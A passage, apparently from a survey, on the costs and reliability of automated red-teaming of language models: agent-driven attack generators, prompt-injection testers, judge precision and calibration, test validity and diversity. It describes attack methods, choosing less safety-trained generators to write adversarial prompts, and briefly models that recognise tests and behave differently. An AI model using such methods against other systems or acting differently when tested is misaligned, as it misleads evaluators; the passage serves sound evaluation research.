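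By 2026, some generators were agents, meaning models that use tools and plan their next steps. In *AutoRISE*, from Microsoft, a coding agent edits the program that writes the attacks. After each five-minute trial, it reads the judges' comments, guesses why the score changed, and keeps the edit only if the score improved. To test how much freedom the agent needs, the researchers ran three versions for 30 trials each against GPT-4.1. In the later trials, 46% of attack attempts succeeded when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

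*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play, with attacker and defender models training against each other. The attacker can try a draft on the defender, read the result and edit the draft before submitting it, much as a human tester would. When both made the same number of trial calls, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5. It also tended to make more trial calls than GPT-5.5.

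### What a run costs

Providers charge for commercial models by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). The total cost of a run is the price of the tokens that the generator, the target and the judges use in one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts, plus the cost of the engineers' time.

The example below uses a price of $8 per million output tokens, which *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) gives for OpenAI's o3 model in mid-2025. The input price of $2 per million tokens and the token counts are assumptions. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so anyone using the example will need to substitute current prices.

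| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per attempt | Cost of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 500 | 100 | $0.0018 | $18 |
| Target model | 100 | 400 | $0.0034 | $34 |
| Three judges | 2,700 | 300 | $0.0078 | $78 |
| **Model fees** | **3,300** | **800** | **$0.0130** | **$130** |

The judges account for 60% of the fees, much as in *AutoRISE*, because each judge must process its instructions, the prompt and the reply.

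Suppose the 10,000 attempts cover 1,000 goals, meaning specific behaviours the developer wants to provoke, with ten attempts at each. If half the goals produce a failure, and a person checks each of those 500 results for 50 cents, checking costs $250, almost twice as much as all the models. If 400 results pass, each usable test costs 95 cents for models and checking together. If an engineer also spends two weeks building and tuning the system at $100 an hour, that adds $8,000 and raises the cost of a usable test to $20.95. A second run that needs no further engineering would again cost 95 cents per usable test.

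More elaborate methods can cost as much as paying people, even before counting engineering costs. At the prices and message lengths in the example, a full Rainbow Teaming run would cost about $560, or $5.60 for each prompt in the grid, compared with the $4.29 to $5.43 that Anthropic's crowdworkers earned per self-rated success. This estimate is rough because Samvelyan and colleagues used open models, which are usually cheaper, and discarded about a quarter of the rewritten prompts before sending them to the target, but their judge processed two replies at a time, which adds to the cost.

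### When the generator refuses

A generator with strong safety training may refuse to write adversarial prompts at all. *AutoRed* compared three generators, each starting from a dataset of 50,000. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 4,512 prompts that the verifier accepted, and the much larger Mistral-Large produced 1,944. Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none, which the researchers attribute to its stronger safety training. They did not count refusals, so the model may also have written prompts too harmless for the verifier to accept.

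If the 50,000 are drafts, the yields are 9.0%, 3.9% and zero. However, *AutoRed* doesn't say whether they are drafts or personas, and its other test had only 373 accepted prompts from 100,000 drafts, a yield of 0.4%. The comparison between the three generators is more reliable than the percentages.

Occasional refusals cost little. If a generator refuses nine requests in ten, each draft takes ten requests on average. In the example above, that would raise the generator's share from $18 to at most $180 and the total model fees from $130 to at most $292. A generator that complies but writes harmless questions wastes more money per draft, because the target has to answer each question and the judges have to read the answers. If the yield is zero, a larger budget won't produce any usable questions.

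The developer then has to find another generator. *AutoRed* deliberately uses a model that follows instructions well but has weaker safety training, and warns that suitable models may become scarce as safety training improves. In its test, the smaller and cheaper Mistral model was also more productive, so a developer doesn't necessarily need the most capable generator. A developer can also train a generator, but that takes computing and engineering work.

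### Reported running costs

In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) ran three published methods against one small Llama model, with the same 18 goals and the same judge. GPTFuzzer rewrites human-written templates and tries each new version on all the goals. PAPILLON starts without templates and writes separately for each goal. AttnGCG uses the target's internal calculations to search for text to append to a request. The last column of the table adds the cost of the machine that all three methods ran on, assuming a rent of $2 an hour.

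| Method | Goals reached | Commercial model fees | Running time | Fees per goal reached | With machine rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | $0.47 | 3.1 hours | $0.03 | $0.45 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | $2.70 | 5.8 hours | $0.68 | $3.57 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | none | 6.4 hours | none | $12.86 |

With only 18 goals, the exact success rates mean little, as Martignago and colleagues acknowledge. The fees also exclude the cost of running the target, which ran on the team's own machine. At rental prices, machine time costs far more than the fees. GPTFuzzer's cost is low partly because it started from 25 templates that people had already written and tested, and the experiment's costs don't include that labour.

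*AutoRISE* spent $41.07 (21 cents per prompt) on 200 prompts aimed at four models with moderate safeguards, and $74.78 (37 cents per prompt) on another 200 aimed at two models with stronger safeguards.

PIMiner is a system that tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that preparing PIMiner cost about $20. This excludes a coding assistant used through a subscription. Without the subscription, calls to the expensive model that devises the attacks would be the largest cost. The paper estimates that training an attacker model by reinforcement learning instead takes around 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. An attacker model trained on one target often works poorly on others, so a developer may have to pay for training again with each new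 target.

Speed varies even more than price. *AutoPI* (2026) ran its own system and PIMiner on two GPUs and got about 100 attempts a minute from the first and 2 from the second. At $2 per GPU-hour, an attempt costs less than a tenth of a cent on the faster system and about 3 cents on the slower one, plus any charge for querying the target. The slower system would need to succeed about fifty times as often per attempt to match the faster one's GPU cost per success.

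A method that uses more tokens per attempt sometimes needs fewer per success. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares methods that attack over a whole conversation. RED QUEEN used 29,500 tokens per conversation and succeeded in 54% of them, or 54,400 tokens per success. X-Teaming used slightly more per conversation, 31,200, but succeeded in 67% and needed only 46,400 per success. *ATTCK-R*'s own method used about 53,200 tokens per conversation and needed the most per success, despite succeeding more often. For all three, one conversation uses at least seven times as many tokens as a single attempt in the worked example.

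Failures can also cost more than successes, because an agent that makes no progress may keep trying. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests how well models can autonomously attack AI systems, successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, while failed runs cost between $0.096 and $133.35. A spending limit for each run keeps a few hopeless goals from using up the budget, though it also cuts off some attacks that would have succeeded later.

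### Whether cheaper tokens lower the bill

Token prices have fallen quickly. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* reports that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens in January 2025 and that o3 cost $8 five months later. If input prices fell in the same proportion, the $130 run in the example would have cost $975 in January 2025.

Newer models use more tokens, which cancels part of the saving. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and providers bill these as output. If the target in the example wrote 4,000 tokens per reply instead of 400, an attempt would cost 4.2 cents instead of 1.3, even if the judges read only the final answer.

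Models with stronger safeguards also take more attempts to break. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) varied the number of attempts allowed per goal, which made little difference with weaker targets. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, most of the improvement came between 10 and 50 attempts, and further attempts added little. A fivefold increase in attempts would cancel most of a 7.5-fold fall in price, leaving the run a third cheaper. If each attempt also used three times as many tokens, the run would cost twice as much as before the price fell. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they illustrate how the effects combine and are not a forecast.

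In *AutoRISE*, the set aimed at better-protected models cost 1.8 times as much as the other, with the same judges. *AutoPI* mentions a competing system whose developers could not afford another round of training against the next, more robust target. *GPT-Red* found that giving the attacker more computing clearly raised its success rate, so a team with a fixed budget has good reason to spend any savings from lower prices on more attempts.

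## Checking the tests and the verdicts

An automated run can produce invalid prompts or wrong verdicts, and developers have to check for each separately. In the bookshop example, a question about the murderer's name is a valid test, but the judge may still wrongly flag a reply that names only the detective.

Automation moves much of the cost from writing to checking. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions. A person who spent ten seconds judging each reply would need about 1,389 hours, which would cost about $20,800 at $15 an hour. If the replies were as long as Anthropic's conversations and took two minutes each, judging them would cost $250,000. Checking that the questions are valid takes more time. Perez and colleagues had a classifier judge the replies instead, which costs very little but makes the results depend on how often the classifier is wrong.

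### Why rare failures produce false alarms

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. It depends on the target model's true failure rate (*p*), on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags (*s*), and on its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless replies it flags by mistake (*f*):

**precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))**

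In an invented example, a target model fails on 2% of 500,000 prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless replies | 9,800 | 480,200 | 490,000 |
| **Total** | **18,800** | **481,200** | **500,000** |

The judge flags 3.76% of the replies, nearly twice the true failure rate, and only 48% of the replies it flags are actual failures. Harmless replies outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. The same judge would have a precision of 98% if half the replies were failures, and 4% if one in a thousand were. A developer who has measured a judge's precision on a set full of successful attacks therefore can't expect the same precision on a well-protected model.

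If people read only the 18,800 flagged replies, they need 52 hours and the cost falls from $20,800 to $783. They confirm 9,000 failures at about 9 cents each, which is plenty for a developer looking for failures to fix. Finding the other 1,000 by reading all the remaining replies would cost about $20 each.

A developer who wants to know how often the model fails also has to check some unflagged replies, because the flagged ones don't show how many failures the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity were 45% instead of 90%, people would confirm 4,500 failures without learning that another 5,500 had gone unflagged. A random sample of the unflagged replies would reveal the problem, and reading 3,000 of them costs $125. In the original example, such a sample would contain about six failures, which implies that the judge missed somewhere between 350 and 2,100 in total, a wide range but one that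 excludes 5,500.

People can estimate the failure rate without reading every flagged reply. Reading a random sample of 2,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged replies costs $500 and gives the rate to within about 0.12 percentage points. Without a judge to flag replies, reading 12,000 drawn at random from the whole set would cost the same and give the rate to within about 0.25 points.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

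If the developer knows the judge's error rates, there is also a way to correct the flagged rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

**true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)**

In the example, (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) recovers the true rate of 2%. The formula becomes unreliable as a judge's verdicts get closer to random guesses, because *s* and *f* converge and the denominator approaches zero.

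Lee and colleagues also show that, without correction, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in the example switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of about 17%. A well-protected model therefore looks worse than it is and a weak one looks better, so the difference between them seems smaller.

To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to label a calibration set, which is a sample of replies that the judge has also rated. In one case, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples give a range less than ten percentage points wide. At ten seconds each, 200 labels cost less than $10, but a ten-point range is too wide to be useful when the failure rate is about 2%. With 100 harmless replies in the calibration set, uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone leaves a margin of about three points either way in the example. Reducing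 that margin to 0.3 points takes about 10,000 harmless replies and costs about $417. Reading a sample of the actual results, as above, gives a more precise estimate at a similar cost. The correction costs less per run if the developer can reuse the calibration set.

A calibration set made with one target model may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against sharing calibration between models by default and asks evaluators to publish the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. Suppose that two models both fail 2% of the time, but the judge's false-positive rate is 2% on the first and 4% on the second, perhaps because of the second model's writing style. The judge flags 3.8% of the first model's replies and 5.7% of the second's. If the developer corrects both figures with the first model's error rates, the results are 2.0% and 4.2%,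 and the second model wrongly appears about twice as unsafe.

### How judges compare with people

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues tested the two models that had scored Rainbow Teaming's results, GPT-4 and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard. Four of the researchers rated 100 replies without knowing what success rate to expect. They counted 70% of the attacks as successful, while GPT-4 counted 66% and Llama Guard counted 77%. GPT-4 agreed with people on 81% of replies, compared with 83% agreement among the people themselves. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that both models could substitute for human judges.

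That conclusion is reasonable for a set in which most attacks succeed, but not for one in which failures are rare. A judge that misclassified 19% of harmful replies and 19% of harmless ones would also agree with people 81% of the time. If only 2% of replies were harmful, it would flag about 20% of all replies, and only 8% of those flagged would be harmful.

A judge's errors also matter more when the generator can learn from them. Samvelyan and colleagues tried a version of their search that kept whichever prompts raised Llama Guard's score. Llama Guard then classified more of the attacks as successful and GPT-4 classified fewer, which suggests that the search was partly exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. A developer can detect this by scoring the finished set with a judge that wasn't used to generate it.

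*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger test with less favourable results. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. From the replies that one automatic judge had flagged, people labelled 6,642 as harmful or harmless. The researchers then compared four other safety judges with the human labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Combining the judges didn't fix this, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

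These figures apply to difficult cases, because the researchers started with replies that a judge had already flagged. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly, which would have used up the labelling budget. It also means that the study can't measure how many failures the first judge missed. The four judges were specialised safety classifiers, one of them built on Llama 2, and the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

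The study provides evidence about the precision of the first judge's flags. Among the flagged replies, it counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, although the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. If the counts are right, only 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. The paper also reports that replies with higher harm ratings were less common, which fits the counts.

A judge's low precision distorts results most when an attack method makes many attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a model that gives 100 harmless replies to a prompt has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. One of the five methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision.

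They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 48%, three independent flags would include at least one real failure 86% of the time. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request may wrongly flag similar replies too. Having a person read the flagged replies until they find a real failure is safer and takes only ten seconds per reply.

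Newer general-purpose models have done better at judging ordinary replies. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tests whether models notice hidden dangers in requests that combine pictures and text, used GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B as judges. On a random sample of 100 cases, their scores matched those of three human experts 86.5% of the time. The judges sometimes gave high marks to a reply just because it contained safety-related words, while the experts marked down replies that buried an important warning at the end of a long, helpful-sounding answer. These errors make a target model look safer than it is, and checking only the replies flagged as unsafe would miss them.

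The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *RubricBench* (2026) tested rubrics, which are lists of criteria for deciding which of two replies is better. People chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, Google's model. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54%, close to chance. In one safety case, the generated rubric ranked the user's instructions above the safety rules, so the judge accepted a reply that broke those rules. A developer who automates the judging may therefore still have to pay people to write the criteria, as *FORTRESS* did for every prompt.

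### Whether generated prompts test the right thing

A test with an invalid prompt is unsound even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured how often automatic changes to a text alter its meaning. They used twelve attack methods to modify reviews, tweets and comments so that classifiers would mislabel them, and collected 1.5 million successful modifications. Such a modification is a fair test only if a person would still give the text its original label. In one case, a program had replaced a disparaging word in a film review with an admiring one, so the classifier's new label was correct.

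Crowdworkers rated 5,581 of the modified texts, with five people reading each. The original label still applied to 67.6% of them. The share was about 81% in the three collections of abusive comments, but only 48% to 52% in the three used for sentiment classification. The difference may arise because an abusive comment often contains several insults and remains abusive even if a program disguises one of them.

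The check cost about $3,200 for some 29,700 ratings, or 57 cents per text. At that price, checking all 1.5 million texts would cost about $860,000. Asthana and colleagues released the whole set and acknowledge that a version containing only human-verified attacks would be much more expensive. Their sample gives users a good estimate of how many texts are invalid, but someone would have to read the texts outside the sample to find and remove the invalid ones.

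Language models rewrite text far more fluently than those programs did, but a fluent prompt can still test the wrong thing. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test set about self-harm, used three models to rewrite forum posts for settings such as a chat with a counsellor. After automated quality checks, two of the researchers compared 270 rewrites with the original posts. They rated the rewrites 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but estimated that about 10% did not preserve the severity of the original. If a rewrite sounds less serious but keeps the original post's label, the judge may count a reasonable reply as a failure to recognise danger.

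The 10% figure is uncertain, with an interval of 6% to 14%. The two reviewers often disagreed about severity, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.32. A prompt that both reviewed counted as a failure if either objected, so requiring both to object would have given a lower figure. Even so, the review found faults that the automated checks had missed.

Human-written and model-written tests on the same subject are hard to compare. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and a team at Anthropic, 2022) includes 24,500 multiple-choice questions about a model's inclinations, such as whether it would seek power. People wrote about a third of them, and models wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked. The human-written and generated questions cover the same 16 topics. A model answers them by describing its own behaviour, so they differ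 from prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 critique, compares newer models' answers to the human-written and generated versions. The share of answers showing the tested inclination differed between versions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests that the versions did not measure the same thing. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones, so a developer could have called it cautious or dangerous depending on which version they used.

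This gap doesn't show which version was better. The researchers found missing answer choices, wrong answer keys and other errors in both. GPT-4o mini also graded every question for quality out of 10, and the generated questions averaged 8.1 while the human-written ones averaged 7.2. The grader came from a different company than the generator, which reduces the risk that it favoured its own style, but the researchers only spot-checked its grades. The response gap shrank to two or three points only when the researchers generated new questions and told the generator to cover the same topics as the human writers. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the choice of topics.

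The critique also proposes an automatic check called limit testing. The researchers ask a model for the best possible answer to each question and then for the worst possible one. If the answer doesn't change, the question may be confusing, have a wrong answer key or trigger a refusal every time. The check takes only two model calls per question and can pick out the questions that a person should read.

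None of these studies had people rate human-written and generated adversarial prompts side by side, so their figures can't show which kind is more valid. The human-written prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues audited also included some that weren't adversarial.

### Why teams postpone validation

Developers often know that their generated tests are not checked enough. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 specialists in responsible AI, all in the United States, in 2024. The interviews covered model-generated data for training or testing other models, including adversarial prompts and judges' scores.

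Generating tests automatically saved a lot of writing time. One interviewee, who was developing an automated red-teaming system, said that a cybersecurity expert might spend up to 45 minutes producing one sample by hand. Other interviewees had to produce thousands of prompts and test models within a few weeks, and in one organisation dozens of teams ran evaluations every week. These interviewees considered it impossible for people to score that many replies.

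Teams mostly checked examples by scrolling through them to see whether they made sense. Interviewees found it hard to keep this consistent across colleagues, and many couldn't define a good test precisely, especially for products that had no real users yet. Some material also needed checking by scarce experts. An interviewee who worked on medical images needed a doctor to say whether the generated ones were realistic. In such cases, generation saves the expert's writing time, but the expert still has to check the results.

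Reading even a few examples can catch serious faults. One interviewee wanted a model to produce replies reflecting a range of stereotypes, but found that "all the responses were about tacos". A single example in the instructions had mentioned Mexican food and overridden the rest. A fault that affects every prompt shows up in the first few, but a reader needs a random sample of about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a hundred. Reading that many takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

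One team treated outputs as high quality if the generator's own confidence score was above 90%, although the interviewee recognised that this was circular. Other teams used the same or similar models to write tests and to score the replies. Interviewees worried that this would amplify the models' biases, because a judge that shares the generator's weaknesses will miss the same problems.

Deadlines were another reason teams did less validation. The interviewee with the automated red-teaming system said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now", and hoped to deal with quality problems later if there was time. Kapania and colleagues report that companies prioritized generating more data to keep up with model development. Their interviews show how teams come to skip validation, but not how often, because the sample was small and not random. A team can count the prompts it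 has generated by the end of the week, but it won't know how many are invalid unless someone reads them.

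## What automated generation leaves out

A generated test set can test too little even if every prompt is valid and every verdict is correct. The prompts may repeat one another, read like nothing a user would type, or miss harms that only people in a particular place or community would think of. Researchers can measure repetition fairly well and realism only roughly. Missed harms are the hardest to measure because nobody has a full list of them.

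### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the prompts in a set have in common. For each prompt, it calculates the fraction of words that also appear in the other prompts, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions. The set's score is the average over all prompts. Suppose testers write three messages to the bookshop's chatbot: "Tell me who the murderer is", "Tell me who the killer is" and "Which character did it?" The first shares five of its six words with the second, three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences, which gives 0.54. The second also scores 0.54, and the third scores 0 because it shares no words with the others. The set's Self-BLEU is therefore 0.36, or 36 on the 100-point scale that Perez and colleagues used.

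Embedding distance compares meanings instead. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The embedding distance of a set is one minus the average similarity of all its pairs. If the three messages had similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80 (invented values), the distance would be only 0.15. The embeddings would show that "Which character did it?" is a paraphrase that Self-BLEU misses.

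Both measures can score a set as diverse even when it keeps testing one harm. A generator might have a widow, a film producer and a school librarian, each with a different story, ask how a novel ends. The wording and subject matter vary, but all three prompts test the rule about endings, and none tests whether the chatbot gives out customers' addresses.

Averaging embedding distance over all pairs of prompts can also hide clusters. A set with 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of an unrelated one contains only two distinct tests, but its average distance is about 0.5 because about half of the pairs join unrelated prompts. Three of the five seed-based methods in *AutoRed*'s comparison score lower than that.

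Counting near-duplicates avoids the problem with averages. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. More than 45% were nearly identical to another prompt (similarity of at least 0.95). At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one request gets credit again for each copy it refuses, so duplicates can make it look safer than it is.

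Testers have to sort a set's prompts by harm to find out whether it repeats one harm. They can place the prompts on a grid of risks and attack styles, like the one in Rainbow Teaming, and count the filled cells. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a grid of 12 kinds of risk and ten styles of attack to compare their generator with an earlier one, MAGIC. Both had an embedding distance of 0.67 near the end of training, but MAGIC's prompts filled 55 of the 120 cells, while DACE's filled 106.

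This count can flatter a set too, because a cell with one prompt counts as much as a cell with a thousand. Entropy takes the proportions into account:

**H = −Σ *p* × log *p***

Here *p* is the share of prompts in each cell. A set that uses *n* cells equally has an entropy of log *n*, so e^*H* is the number of equally used cells that would give the same entropy. The published entropies correspond to about 29 cells for MAGIC and 32 for DACE. DACE reached almost twice as many cells, but most of the extra ones must have held very few prompts. DACE also keeps a pool of successful attacks for later training, which was spread much more evenly, equivalent to 74 cells.

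### Why generators repeat themselves

Methods that rewrite seed prompts can only vary what the seeds contain. In *AutoRed*'s comparison, the embedding distances between prompts in the same set ranged from 0.29 to 0.67 for the five seed-based methods, and were 0.80 and 0.83 for its own two sets, which were written without seeds. Some of this gap may come from templates, since prompts that share a long template will have similar embeddings even when the requests inside them differ. GPTFuzzer, which uses templates, produced prompts that were far from their seeds (0.91) but closer to each other (0.65).

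Even without seeds, the prompts in *AutoRed* were spread unevenly over subjects. Among the generator personas with high success rates, 55% worked in healthcare, construction or manufacturing, and only 2% had a negative attitude. A developer who looked only at embedding distance would not notice either pattern.

Rewarding a generator only for success is another cause of repetition. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to write prompts that draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the reply was toxic with a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. Over two runs, an average of 31% of the replies were toxic, compared with less than 1% of the text GPT-2-xl wrote unprompted. Without the bonus, the generator wrote little except the words "would" and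 "you", and no reply was toxic, whereas the generator that collapsed onto "invisible" kept finding failures.

The bonus prevented the collapse, but it didn't make the generator cover many harms. Casper and colleagues print five random examples from each of two runs. One set is all about men and women, and the other is mostly about gay people or the police. A generator can get a bonus for different wording or embeddings while staying on one subject.

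Yu and colleagues therefore reward their generator for using neglected cells of the grid:

**diversity reward = entropy gained by adding the prompt / largest gain possible from any cell**

A prompt in the emptiest cell gets a reward of 1, and a prompt that makes the distribution less even gets 0. The reward has to be divided because one more prompt hardly changes the entropy of a large collection, so the undivided reward would shrink as training went on. If the attack fails, the generator gets only half the reward, which still rewards some exploration.

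The grid comparison is biased towards DACE, because DACE's training rewarded filling the cells. DACE's generator also labels its own prompts, whereas the researchers had to classify MAGIC's afterwards. A test on four models that neither generator had trained against is more independent. After 300 training steps, DACE's generator succeeded on an average of 68% of 600 harmful requests and MAGIC's on 14%. An untrained generator succeeded on 33%, and MAGIC's had done much better earlier in its training. These results fit the idea that a generator which keeps repeating a few strategies becomes much less effective against other targets, although the two systems differ in more than the diversity reward.

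Filling the grid does not test for risks that its designers left out. Yu and colleagues took their risk categories from Meta's safety taxonomy but omitted two, including sexual content, so a set could fill all 120 cells without testing for either. The grid also describes only single messages. The researchers trained a defending model on DACE's attacks, then attacked it over several turns. These attacks still succeeded on 79% of 158 harmful requests.

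### Whether prompts resemble real use

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the text before it:

**log perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier text)**

A perplexity of 40 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely ones. Nonsense strings have very high perplexity, so developers can use it to filter out some attacks.

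In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to find likely text that led to unsafe replies. Its prompts had an average log perplexity of 3.67 (a perplexity of about 39), compared with either 4.28 or 4.42 (about 72 or 83) for human-written prompts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set. The human-written figure is uncertain because the results table mixes up the citations for two rows. A safety classifier rated 39% of the replies to the generated prompts as probably unsafe, compared with at most 6% for the human-written prompts.

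Low perplexity doesn't show that the generated prompts were more realistic. Hardy and colleagues had trained the generator to write text that was probable under the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model's own kind of writing is probable under that model. Text from the same model without any attack training had the lowest log perplexity, 3.07. People make typing errors, use slang and change the subject, all of which can raise perplexity. The target was also a base model, which continues text and isn't trained as a chatbot, while the crowdworkers had written their prompts for chatbots.

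When the researchers gave likelihood less weight in the reward in the experiment, the generator's attacks succeeded more often, but its prompts became less likely. A developer who wants natural prompts may therefore have to accept a lower attack success rate.

A more direct check is to compare tests with what users actually send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release, and compared these predictions with ones from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

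When the frequency of a harm changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging set did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Real users wrote the prompts in both, but selecting prompts for difficulty was enough to make the challenging set a poor predictor. A test set can therefore be unrepresentative even when its prompts are naturally worded.

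The simulation also made large errors. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. Replaying conversations also covers only what users already do. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies would probably not appear in 1.3 million conversations, and Williams and colleagues say that adversarial tests remain crucial for such rare harms. Outside testers can replay public collections of chats, which gave weaker but still useful predictions.

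Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate tests from real use. In most collections of deception tests, the probe classified most prompts as tests. It was less accurate on a collection of short prompts about lifelike situations, perhaps because they resembled real use. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test far more often in traditional evaluations than in replayed conversations.

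Some evidence suggests that having a model rewrite test material has little effect on results. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. An automatic filter still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and tests on those 184 and their originals showed no significant differences. However, the tested models received the posts as material for harmless tasks, not as adversarial prompts. The rewrites also kept the meaning of real posts, so the experiment tested a generator's phrasing but not its choice of what to write about.

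Other comparisons of "synthetic" and real prompts don't involve generators. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a set of 2,546 prompts selected from more than a million real conversations. Models showed different patterns of toxicity on these prompts than on RealToxicityPrompts. The paper describes RealToxicityPrompts as synthetic, but its prompts came from web pages, so the comparison is between chat messages and fragments of web text.

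Developers can make generated prompts more realistic by giving the generator better source material. The *SSP-Bench* (2026) generator works from reports of real AI incidents and earlier adversarial prompts. It is instructed to write one to three sentences, because real users write short requests, and to use direct phrasing without role-play.

Directly worded prompts may resemble those of ordinary users more than those of determined attackers. Golchin and Wetter criticise AdvBench and another popular set, HarmBench, for prompts that openly name a crime or mention not getting caught, which they say even unskilled attackers rarely do. They base this on the sets' most frequent phrases and a general account of how attackers behave, not on a sample of real attacks. They also work for Labelbox, which sells data labelling and so benefits from demand for better datasets. Still, a developer has to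 decide whether a set should imitate curious users or people who hide their intentions, because the same prompt is unlikely to be realistic for both.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that a test set made up entirely of polished expert questions will also miss important failures. The paper's own set combines real questions, left mostly unedited, with expert-written prompts for situations that users rarely raise and generated prompts to fill the remaining gaps.

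### Tests that are hard for models but not for people

A prompt can also be difficult because it is ambiguous. Many people would fail to answer "What is a capital of Georgia?" as its author intended, because Georgia is both a country and an American state. A model's failure on such a question isn't evidence of a weakness in the model. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, AdvScore, that is high only when skilled people do better than skilled models.

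The calculation starts with answers from both people and models and estimates how likely each of them is to answer a question correctly:

**probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))**

β is the skill of the person or model and θ is the difficulty of the question, so the probability is 50% when they are equal. γ is higher when the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers more sharply. An ambiguous question has a γ near zero, since skill doesn't help much. The score for a question is then:

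**AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)**

μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. δ measures how much the estimates differ among the most skilled people, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with γ. If skilled people are right 80% of the time and skilled models 50%, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.5, the score is 0.41. If the models are right 80% of the time and the people 50%, it is −0.41.

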